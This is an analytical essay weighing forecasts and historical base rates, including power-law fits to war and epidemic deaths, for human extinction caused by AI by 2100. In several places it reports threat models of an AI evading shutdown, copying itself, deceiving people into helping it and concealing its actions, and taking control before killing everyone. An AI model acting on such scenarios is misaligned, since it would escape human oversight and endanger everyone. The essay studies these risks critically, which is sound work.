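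Most arguments about killing everyone would still hold after such a discovery. One team wrote that "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone". Another reasoned that tracking people down until fewer than 5,000 remained would take so many resources that an AI would have to be "explicitly focused on causing human extinction". A third expected the armed forces of the nuclear powers to attack a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of the mines and factories it needed.

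Several teams pointed to people in remote places. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold for extinction. Another team claimed that a single tribe that isolated itself completely would be enough for humanity to survive even the worst engineered disease. That may be true, but the tournament would have counted the outcome as extinction if the tribe had fewer than 5,000 members.

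As some forecasters pointed out, these arguments could be weaker if advanced AI develops "technologies not currently contemplated". The rationales don't show how much each argument lowered the medians, and part of the scepticism was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2100.

### The sceptics and the concerned

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely engaged with the case for concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project that tested this suspicion in April and May 2023. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament, nine of whom were superforecasters. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above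 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the two groups' medians do not show what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe.

The participants worked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists.

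The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the economy stayed tiny for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

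Each group could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they stayed so far apart. The sceptics stressed that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that the case for concern was mostly theoretical. One concerned participant, summarising the sceptics' case, wrote that killing everyone with current technology seemed "extremely (like 0.1%) unlikely". The groups disagreed about whether it would remain so hard for an advanced AI. They also disagreed about smaller death tolls. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill over 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent, against 32 percent for the concerned group.

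The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project also describes the sceptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly", which made rapid extinction seem unlikely to them. The concerned group instead started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 percent, and the concerned group's was 88 percent. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40 percent. The groups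 agreed less than these last figures suggest, because the outcomes included a halving of the population and widespread misery as well as extinction.

The sceptics' low estimate for 2100 therefore depends heavily on timing. They base their belief in slow change on the history of technology and institutions, so it could be wrong even if every figure for past death tolls were right.

The sceptics also said what would change their minds. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris in an interview that the sceptics saw about a 1 percent chance that an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. If that happened, he said, they would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is still far below ten percent.

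### RAND's attempt to prove itself wrong

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined the difficulty of killing everyone in more detail. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They supposed that humans were too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to prove themselves wrong by finding such a scenario. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or a change in the climate, not whether it would want to.

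Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear war did not refute the hypothesis, because even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports a different reason from the same study, that strict safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. The study warns that this could change if governments let AI into the chain of decisions. The number and spread of people offer more lasting protection than the safeguards.

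For disease, dispersal was again the main obstacle. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. To cause extinction, an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

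The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, but deliberate and much stronger heating might not. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but finds it unclear what AI would contribute.

The team derived four things from the three scenarios that an AI would need to cause extinction. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it did, and keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

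The study makes a good case that extinction by these three means could not happen by accident, but it gives much less support to the claim that ten percent is too high. Vermeer and his colleagues did not estimate a probability, and they doubted that such estimates were useful for policy. Their hypothesis was also easy to defend, because a scenario can be dangerous without being *conclusively* an extinction threat. Examining the means one at a time may understate the danger because, as Vermeer and his colleagues say, an attacker could combine them, and the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

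### How past disasters ended

The way in which past disasters ended is also evidence of how hard it is to reach everyone. In an epidemic that spreads from person to person, the number of cases grows only while each patient infects more than one other person. Suppose that a patient infects *R* people when nobody is immune. When only a share *s* of the population can still catch the disease, the patient infects *R* × *s* people, so the epidemic shrinks once *s* falls below 1/*R*. In the simplest textbook model, the share *z* of people who have caught the disease by the end satisfies

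1 − *z* = e^(−*Rz*).

At *R* = 2, about 80 percent of people catch the disease. If it kills half of those infected, about 40 percent of the population dies. At *R* = 5, about 0.7 percent of people escape infection, which is about 56 million in a population of 8 billion. The model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else. In reality, some people flee, isolate themselves or live in remote places, so more escape infection than the model predicts.

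Other disasters have slowed for other reasons. Armies usually stop killing when the enemy surrenders, partly because conquerors want people who can work and pay taxes. After a famine, fewer people share the next harvest, if enough farmers and seed remain to grow one. The killing tended to slow as victims became scarce, scattered or protected.

The death tolls and the difficulty of reaching the last survivors make a stronger argument for the sceptics together than either would alone. The difficulty could explain why past disasters left survivors, but the explanation needs evidence. The historical record shows that distance and isolation protected people from very different disasters, even in societies with no vaccines and little ability to coordinate. On this view, it is no accident that nothing has come close to killing everyone, and anyone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at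 10% or more should explain how AI would overcome obstacles that stopped everything else.

An AI might also face an obstacle that no plague did, because today's AI runs on power stations and data centres that people maintain. The RAND study concluded that if enough people died, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down, and an AI that depended on it would stop before it could reach the remaining communities. This protection would disappear if robots could do the maintenance.

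If someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI will try to kill everyone before 2100, they would have to expect these obstacles to stop about 96 in 100 such attempts to agree with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. A person who puts the chance of an attempt at one in five and expects half of attempts to succeed arrives at 10 percent. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately about whether an AI will try to kill everyone and still give very different extinction estimates, if they disagree strongly about whether anyone would survive.

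### Whether an AI would pursue survivors

Nothing directs a plague toward the people it has missed, and most armies leave distant villages alone. But, as Scott Alexander points out, an AI could hunt survivors down, so the way past disasters slowed down is poor evidence that one caused by AI would. Some killers in history have searched for survivors, notably in genocides, but they were trying to destroy one people, not the whole species.

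*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which the Existential Risk Observatory published a month after the RAND study, takes the reply further. It argues that an AI would not need to kill many people to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. Once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by any method and over any length of time. Remote communities would no longer be safe, because nobody would be left to stop the AI from searching for them.

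This is a serious objection to the RAND study, which looked at direct attempts to kill everyone, but it is less damaging to a forecast with a deadline. If an AI took control in 2090 and the last people died in 2300, a forecaster who gave a low probability of extinction by 2100 would have been right. The Dutch comparison also has limits. The figure leaves out soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of their people to live. People who knew they would all die would have no reason to surrender, though an AI might be able to hide its intentions.

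The sceptics' simpler answer is that an AI would have no reason to hunt down people who could not threaten it. One team in the tournament compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would hardly bother to exterminate. Another thought that even an AI trying to turn everything into paper clips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. An AI trying to avoid being switched off would have even less reason to search those places, since nobody there could switch it off.

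This answer is persuasive about deliberate pursuit, but some of the tournament's forecasters described futures in which an AI killed people without pursuing them. The AI might use up something that all humans need, or change the environment to suit its machines. Distance protects people much less from a change to the whole planet than from dangers that travel from place to place. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humanity if they happened now. According to the RAND study, its climate scenario could not come about unintentionally, because it would take so much effort and an AI would have to conceal that effort. But this reasoning assumes that humans would still be in a position to object.

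A human could also supply the motive that an AI lacked. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as the two threats with "extinction potential" this century. An editorial in the journal called the likelihood of both low. The commission was therefore more pessimistic about nuclear war than RAND, while the editorial was closer to the sceptics on the odds. Most people who might misuse AI want to defeat an enemy or make money, and would have no more reason than an indifferent AI to kill people in the Sahara. The few who wanted everyone dead would still need an AI that could carry on after most of its maintainers, and perhaps they too, had died.

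## What curves fitted to past death tolls imply

The RAND team declined to give a probability, and the superforecasters' rationales contain little arithmetic about past disasters. Other people have tried to calculate from past death tolls how often a disaster should kill everyone. For armed conflict alone, their results range from about a 1 in 20 chance per year to zero, and one person got both of these figures from the same data.

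### From death tolls to a probability

To extrapolate from past death tolls to extinction, an analyst first chooses a variable, such as deaths per war or the share of humanity that dies in a year. The analyst then sets a minimum size for the events to include, because small events are poorly recorded and often follow a different pattern from large ones. The next step is to fit a curve to how often events above that threshold exceed each size, and the last is to read the curve's value at a death toll of 100 percent of humanity.

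The most common curve is the power law, also called a Pareto distribution. If *x* is the share killed and *m* is the size at which the curve starts,

P(share > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α, so ln P = α ln *m* − α ln *x*.

On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −α, and at 100 percent (*x* = 1) it gives *m*^α.

An extinction probability extrapolated from past death tolls can depend heavily on which part of the data the curve is fitted to. Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) reports that armed conflict killed more than 0.0322 percent of humanity in half of the years between 1400 and 2000, and more than 0.215 percent in a tenth of them. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.85 and implies a 0.055 percent annual chance that conflict kills everyone, or one extinction in about 1,800 years. The toll exceeded 0.597 percent in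 a twentieth of the years and reached 0.992 percent in the worst of the 601 years. A power law through these two higher points has an exponent of 6.7 and implies an annual chance of about 6 in 10^17. Two points are too few for a serious fit, but real fits have the same weakness.

### Wars since 1816

Stephen Clare, who studies the risk of war between great powers, assumed that wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths would keep breaking out about once every two years. He estimated their sizes with a power law from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. Under that curve, each war has a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as deadly as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion battle deaths. With about 39 wars before 2100, the chance that at least one causes 8 billion battle deaths is 1.2 percent. Clare thought it more likely than not that major war had become rarer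 and less prone to escalate since 1945, so his final estimate was just under 1 percent, or about 0.012 percent a year.

Grilo objected that a power law treats the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion exactly like the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though 80 billion deaths are impossible. He therefore tried 111 types of curve. He used the yearly deaths of combatants from fighting, disease and hunger between 1816 and 2014, as shares of world population, and assumed that as many civilians died as combatants. He fitted the curves to the worst tenth of the years, about 20 of them. Across the 100 curves that fitted best, the median probability of extinction from war was 6.36 in 10^14 a year, or about 1 in 16 trillion.

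This is about two billion times lower than Clare's figure, and almost none of the gap comes from the data. When Grilo fitted only a power law to his yearly figures, he got 0.0122 percent a year, almost the same as Clare's figure. The curves agree closely over the 20 observed years and then diverge. The generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians recommend on theoretical grounds for the largest values in a sample, gave exactly zero. A few other curves gave more than 1 percent a year.

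The estimate therefore depends on how one combines the curves. The mean risk across the same 100 curves is 0.132 percent a year, or about 9 percent by 2100. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for something close to the mean, because a person who does not know which curve is correct should average the probabilities they give. Grilo replied that a single extreme curve can determine a simple mean. His 33 best-fitting curves all give practically zero, and adding the 34th raises the mean to 6 in a million. He also pointed out that for the yearly risk to be as high as 0.012 percent, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need about a 15 percent chance of killing everyone.

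Grilo has good reason to weight the curves unequally, but no sensible weighting produces his median. To get 6 in 10^14 overall, a forecaster would have to give the power law a weight of less than one in a billion. Twenty observations cannot justify that much confidence that the power law is wrong, especially when specialists consider it plausible. Clare and a colleague, Rani Martin, found seven works that fitted a power law to war deaths, and the fit was plausible in all seven. Only two of them had tested other curves, and in both, some of the alternatives fitted about as well.

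Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high, and after seeing the 15 percent figure he thought it might have been ten times too high. He still thought a result as small as Grilo's meant something had gone wrong, because if the risk started that low, hardly any evidence about weapons or politics could raise it to a noticeable level. Grilo describes his number as a starting point that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, told him that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science."

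Clare also objected to counting years instead of wars. Researchers on war normally count each war once, and the years of a single war are not independent, since a high death toll in 1943 makes a high one in 1944 more likely. Grilo used years because people keep having children during a war. A war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not necessarily cause extinction, and the world's population grew during both world wars. This is a fair point about long wars, but a war could also kill everyone in three years by killing a third of the original population in each, and a curve for single years ignores the tendency of one such year to follow another. The choice hardly mattered for the power law, at least, since Clare and Grilo obtained nearly the same figure.

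Clare also doubted whether wars two centuries apart belong on one curve. Machine guns, bombers and global alliances made the Second World War possible, but about a third of the data come from before 1900. Grilo answered that weapons have improved for six centuries without a clear trend in the share of humanity that conflicts kill.

### Six centuries of conflict

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo used a longer dataset, the Conflict Catalog, which covers 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths but misses most of the early deaths. Peter Brecke, who compiled it, guessed that it contains 3 to 5 percent of the true total for 1400, about 10 percent for 1700 and 90 percent for 1900, and warned that these figures were little better than wild guesses. Grilo used them to scale up the recorded deaths.

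The correction moves the worst years from the two world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, mainly because of the Thirty Years' War. It multiplies all deaths in 1630 by nearly twelve, wherever they occurred, although the catalogue is more complete for Europe, where that war took place, than for other regions. The top of the distribution, which matters most for extinction, therefore depends a good deal on Brecke's guess.

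Across all the types of curve, the median annual chance of extinction was zero, and the 95th percentile was 5.02 percent. Grilo rejects the second figure as clearly too high, because at that rate humanity would have had only about 4 chances in 10^14 of surviving from 1400 to 2000. This test can rule out high rates but not low ones. At Clare's 0.012 percent a year, humanity would have had a 93 percent chance of surviving those six centuries.

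Because the curves disagreed so much, Grilo gave more weight to power laws and varied the threshold instead. A line fitted to the worst 48 percent of years gave about 0.012 percent a year, close to Clare's result. Using only years in which conflict killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity lowered this to roughly 0.001 percent, and using only the 32 worst years lowered it to 9 in 10^12. Grilo trusts the last figure most because those years came closest to extinction, and he considers 32 points enough.

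That sample is smaller than it looks, because several of the worst years belong to the same war. The end of any sample is also noisy, and one comment that Grilo quotes warns that the frequency of the largest events often seems to fall steeply even when the true distribution is a power law. Grilo accepts this but still takes the steep fall as some evidence of a thinner tail. He may be right. The political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky have suggested that very large wars become too unpopular and too complicated to keep growing, which could explain a thinner tail. Clare and Martin were not fully convinced, and this kind of explanation would need support from research on how wars escalate, because death tolls cannot provide it.

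### Epidemics and the 1/r rule

Grilo also applied the method to epidemics between 1500 and 2023, but the estimated extinction risk did not fall steadily as he raised the threshold for including a year. Years in which epidemics killed at least 0.2 percent of humanity gave a risk of 0.02 percent a year. The risk rose to 0.08 percent with a threshold of 1.3 percent, dropped to one in a million at 7.3 percent, and then rose to one in 100,000. It became astronomically small only when he used the two worst years alone, which he considered too few. He concluded that, judging by past deaths, a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction, though he personally thinks the chance of a natural pandemic doing so is below 1 in 10 billion a year.

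A reader who had analysed the same data objected that the most severe pandemics are rarer than a power law predicts. He found that a curve that falls faster at the high end fits well and gives much lower probabilities.

A worse problem is that much of the apparent risk from the largest epidemics comes from the correction for missing deaths. Grilo had no estimate of how incomplete the epidemic data were, so he reused Brecke's guesses for conflicts. The six worst years in the corrected data are 1519, 1520 and 1545 to 1548, when Old World diseases were spreading in the Americas. Their death rates add up to about half of humanity. But Koch and colleagues estimate that the Americas had lost 56 million people by 1600, or 11 percent of humanity, and even much higher estimates are far below half. Without the correction, the death rate in the worst year, 1520, would fall from 10.3 percent to less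 than 0.7 percent.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds that the frequency of fast disasters killing more than 1 percent of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share killed. Extending this power law to 100 percent gives a 0.02 percent chance of extinction per year, or about 1.5 percent by 2100. Steinhardt does not make this extrapolation, and since the rule fails for events below 1 percent, it may also fail for events that kill nearly everyone.

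Still, Steinhardt's rule requires less extrapolation than Grilo's curves. The largest event in Steinhardt's list, the Black Death, killed 27 percent of humanity by his estimate, so extinction would be less than four times as large. The worst year in Grilo's conflict data killed about 1 percent, so extinction would be about a hundred times as large. Much of this difference arises because Steinhardt measures deaths per event and Grilo measures deaths per year. Steinhardt's high toll for the Black Death, spread evenly over seven years, would be about 4 percent a year. The shorter extrapolation also depends on a few medieval death tolls, which may be half as large as Steinhardt assumes.

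The table sets the main results side by side, with the yearly chances converted into a chance by 2100.

| Data | Curve | Chance per year that everyone dies | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast disasters above 1% of humanity | 1/*r* rule, continued to 100% | 1 in 5,000 | 1.5% |
| Battle deaths per war | Braumoeller's power law, as adjusted by Clare | 1 in 8,000 | 0.9% |
| War deaths per year, 1816–2014 | mean of 100 curves | 1 in 760 | 9% |
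| War deaths per year, 1816–2014 | median of the same 100 curves | 1 in 16 trillion | 5 in a trillion |
| Conflict deaths per year, 1400–2000 | power law, worst 48% of years | 1 in 8,000 | 0.9% |
| Conflict deaths per year, 1400–2000 | power law, worst 32 years | 1 in 110 billion | 7 in 10 billion |
| Epidemic deaths per year, 1500–2023 | power law, years above 1.3% | 1 in 1,200 | 6% |
| Epidemic deaths per year, 1500–2023 | power law, years above 7.3% | 1 in a million | 0.007% |

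### A variable with an upper limit

No disaster can kill more than 100 percent of humanity, but a power law has no upper limit. The same problem arises with natural hazards. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that power laws usually hold only over a limited range, partly because the size of the system limits how large an event can be. A wildfire, for instance, cannot burn more forest than there is.

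Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, devised a way to include the limit. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that had each killed more than 3,000 people, and scaled the deaths to today's population. The tail was extremely heavy, with an exponent of about 0.63. Below 1, the average of an unlimited power law is infinite, and the annihilation of humanity would be only a matter of time. Their solution is to stretch the scale so that the limit moves to infinity. If *y* is the share of humanity killed, the stretched value is very nearly

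−ln(1 − *y*).

A loss of 1 percent stays almost exactly 1 percent, and a loss of 19 percent, their figure for the worst conflict on the list, becomes 21 percent. A loss of 99 percent becomes 461 percent, and a loss of 100 percent, or extinction, becomes infinite. They fit the curve on this stretched scale, which has no upper limit, and then convert the results back.

They use this method to estimate that conflicts above their threshold (145,000 deaths at today's population) kill about 37 million people on average, twice the average of the recorded tolls. They do not calculate a probability of extinction, but their fitted values allow a rough estimate. Without the limit, a conflict above the threshold would have about an 18 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With the limit, that chance is zero, but the chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, the tournament's definition of extinction,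 is about 3 in 10,000.

So a limit on the death toll does not by itself make the probability of near-total loss negligible. But the figure of 3 in 10,000 is no more reliable than the others, because it depends on the formula used to stretch the scale, and another formula with the same limit could give a very different result. Cirillo and Taleb stress that a tail with a distant limit looks the same as one with no limit until events come close to the limit, and no recorded war has come close.

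This also weakens part of Grilo's explanation for his low estimates. He writes that the tail of conflict deaths should fall faster above 0.1 percent of humanity because deaths cannot exceed the population. But a limit at 100 percent has almost no effect on events a thousand times smaller. If the tail does fall faster there, something else must cause it, and that cause might not limit other kinds of disaster.

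The same method gave a similar result for disease. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC and fitted a tail to the 25 that had killed more than about 200,000 people. Their central estimate corresponds to an exponent of 0.62, but two standard errors in either direction give a range of about 0.4 to 1.7. Even without the limit, a loss of 100 percent could then be anywhere from about a fiftieth to about two-fifths as likely as a loss of 10 percent.

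The epidemics may not follow a power law. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 events and found that a log-normal distribution fitted about as well as a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so the frequency of events drops faster and faster as they get larger. A log-normal is often hard to rule out. Language Log's *One law to rule them all?* quotes researchers who tested many supposed power laws and could exclude the log-normal in only one of their data sets.

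### How far the fits can be trusted

The curves are useful for death tolls near those already observed, but their estimates diverge well short of extinction. In Grilo's long conflict dataset, the yearly chance of losing at least 1 percent of humanity is 0.6 percent under the power law, 1.8 percent under the generalised Pareto and 0.5 percent under the median of all the curves. For a loss of at least 10 percent, the generalised Pareto still gives 0.25 percent a year, but the other two give practically zero.

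This supports moderate scepticism about extinction from familiar kinds of war and plague. The power laws fitted to many observations put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent, and there are good reasons to think that real tails fall faster. The higher figures in the table come from weighting all curves equally or from inflated tolls for sixteenth-century epidemics. Past deaths give little support to a 10 percent chance of extinction by ordinary war or natural disease this century, and no more to a chance of one in a trillion, which would require near certainty about the shape of the curve where there are no observations.

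Grilo doesn't extend his result to AI in general. One reader asked whether the same method, applied to deaths from cars and factory machinery, would show that AI could not kill everyone. Grilo agreed that it would be a mistake to put AI in that category, and said an astronomically low yearly risk of extinction from AI would not make sense. But he thinks past conflicts are strong evidence against extinction through a war or terrorist attack that uses AI. For AI as a whole, he considers the ways other species have died out a better comparison.

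## The case that AI is too new for the record to apply

Vasco Grilo would not extend his curves for war to AI in general, and many people with double-digit estimates think nobody should. In their view, past death tolls come from particular causes, such as plague bacteria, armies and failed harvests. None of these causes was a system more capable than humans, so the tolls are not evidence of what such a system would do. If they are right, the argument's second premise fails, and estimates for AI need not start from a low base rate.

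### Starships, cars and asteroids

Scott Alexander argued for this view in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen also thought AI was radically new. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he wrote that most Americans have lived their lives without truly radical technological change. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to. He concluded that extinction by AI is one "distant" possibility among many and that society should go ahead with AI.

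Alexander replied that ignorance is no reason for comfort. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, they would have no base rate for such visits, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. He also rejected two other ways of reaching a low number. One is to list a hundred things the aliens might want, such as studying humans or buying uranium for their reactor, and give extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one item in the hundred. But the items are not equally likely, and doubling the list would halve the estimate. The other is to put the chance at zero until there is proof. Alexander compared this to the doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

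The starship is a good answer to Cowen, but much of its force comes from details other than novelty. Its builders must be far more capable than humans, and they have sent it towards Earth. A comet of a colour no astronomer had seen before would be just as unprecedented, but few people would expect it to kill anyone. The starship is alarming because its builders are powerful and their intentions are unknown, so the case for alarm about AI needs similar grounds.

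The reader who asked Grilo about cars and factory machinery made a related point. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, or about 0.015 percent of humanity, and the number changes little from year to year. A curve fitted to those deaths would give an astronomically low chance of extinction, which is correct for cars but isn't evidence about AI. The reader added that people who fear extinction through war are also imagining a new kind of war. Grilo disagreed about war, partly because the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has, on one estimate, fallen by 89 percent since 1962. A claim that a risk is new therefore needs its own evidence, because otherwise people could use it to dismiss any base rate they disliked.

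Ryan Greenblatt argued that if Grilo applied his method to the past 200 years of deaths from asteroids, it would give an absurdly low chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Grilo answered that his method suits war much better. He guessed that asteroids had killed fewer than 800 people in their worst year, one ten-millionth of today's population, so a curve would have to extend over seven powers of ten to reach extinction, compared with two and a half for war. He also cited a 2022 model that puts the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about 2 in a trillion per century, which suggests that a very low result would not be far wrong. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, which most of humanity would survive. Researchers can also estimate the risk from asteroids with better evidence than death tolls, by counting objects in space and craters on the ground, but nobody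 has an equivalent count for AI.

The most direct historical record for AI is the deaths it has already caused. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for the risk from superhuman AI, Zach Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from a database of AI incidents. He found at most a few dozen in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten by a more reasonable count. The curves he fitted put the yearly chance of 8 billion deaths between zero and about 1 in 10,000, but none of them passed a test of fit, and he considers the exercise uninformative about extinction.

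### What follows from having no base rate

Novelty may be a good reason to set past death tolls aside. That removes one reason for a low estimate without supplying a reason for a high one. Let *q* be the probability that AI belongs with past disasters and inventions after all, *p*₀ the chance of extinction if it does, and *p*₁ the chance if it does not. Then

P(extinction) = *q* · *p*₀ + (1 − *q*) · *p*₁.

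Suppose the probability of extinction from AI is 1 percent if the historical record applies. To reach an overall estimate of at least 10 percent, someone who is certain that the record doesn't apply needs to put the probability of extinction in that case at 10 percent. Someone who thinks the record has an even chance of applying needs to put it at 19 percent, and someone who is 90 percent sure that the record applies needs 91 percent. Evidence that AI is new makes the record less likely to apply, but only an argument about what AI systems could and would do can establish how likely extinction is if it doesn't.

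The formula also limits how much history can reassure sceptics. A person who sees a one-in-five chance that AI is truly unlike anything before it, and a 10 percent chance of extinction in that case, must put the overall risk of extinction at 2 percent or more, however mild past disasters were. To agree with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, that person would have to lower the 10 percent figure, *p*₁, to below 2 percent.

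Alexander says a person who knows nothing about a question should answer 50 percent, as when asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. He uses this to argue that anyone with a different number, including Cowen, must be relying on more than uncertainty and should present a specific case, though he doesn't apply the 50 percent to AI himself. But a default of 50 percent has the same fault as the list of a hundred alien motives, because the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Extinction gets a half if the only other outcome is survival, but a third if the outcomes are extinction, permanent rule by machines and continued human control. Forecasters also aren't as ignorant about extinction as they are about bloxors, since they know that 8 billion scattered people are hard to kill.

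The people with the highest estimates do not rely on novelty alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they mean the title almost literally. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that a smarter-than-human AI would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end, killing humanity in the process. This is a claim about *p*₁, and it could be false even if AI is entirely new.

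Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who agree that AI is unprecedented can still answer these differently. In *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter grants that AI is probably different from other technologies but rejects the claim that doom is nearly inevitable. Another points out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing the long-term effects of nuclear power. Cowen's uncertainty about the distant future therefore does not answer a specific argument about what a system would do soon after someone built it.

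### Earlier fears of new technology

Sceptics reply that every feared technology was new once. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation, but grants that each prediction should be judged separately. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, who warned about overpopulation and expected "the end" within 15 years. In a Guardian review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, David Shariatmadari (2025) mentions Malthus, the Y2K bug and Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

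The sceptics' reply works well if someone offers novelty as evidence of danger. If AI is going to kill everyone, it is certain to be new, because nothing has killed everyone before. But it is nearly as certain to be new if it is harmless, because printing, electricity and bicycles were also new. Novelty is therefore about equally probable either way, but to raise the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 10 percent, it would have to be eleven times as probable if AI is going to kill everyone as if it is not.

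The reply is much weaker as evidence that AI is safe. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, concludes from past predictions that people overestimate the harms of new technology, and he would bet that this time is no different. Fears in the 1960s of mass unemployment from automation fit this pattern. But he also cites an astronomer who dismissed online commerce, an economist who thought the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, and a chief executive who saw no future for the iPhone. All three underestimated a new technology, which is evidence that experts predict badly and can err in either direction.

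Some warnings also look like false alarms because people acted on them. In *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the ozone layer, which began to recover after governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying it. They argue that some dangers are real and others are fake, so people have to look at the details of each case. According to Shariatmadari, their book also names leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. Those examples show that warnings can be right, but neither danger came close to killing everyone.

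Nobody seems to have properly counted how many past warnings about technology were correct and how many were mistaken. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for a list of past claims that a technology would bring catastrophe. Its author had asked several people in AI safety for such a list and found none. The list would record, for instance, whether several people working on the technology had thought it dangerous. That criterion would probably distinguish AI from bicycles but not from nuclear weapons. *Marcel2's quick takes*, on the same forum, objects that sceptics' lists tend to leave out technologies that people had good reason to fear, such as nuclear weapons.

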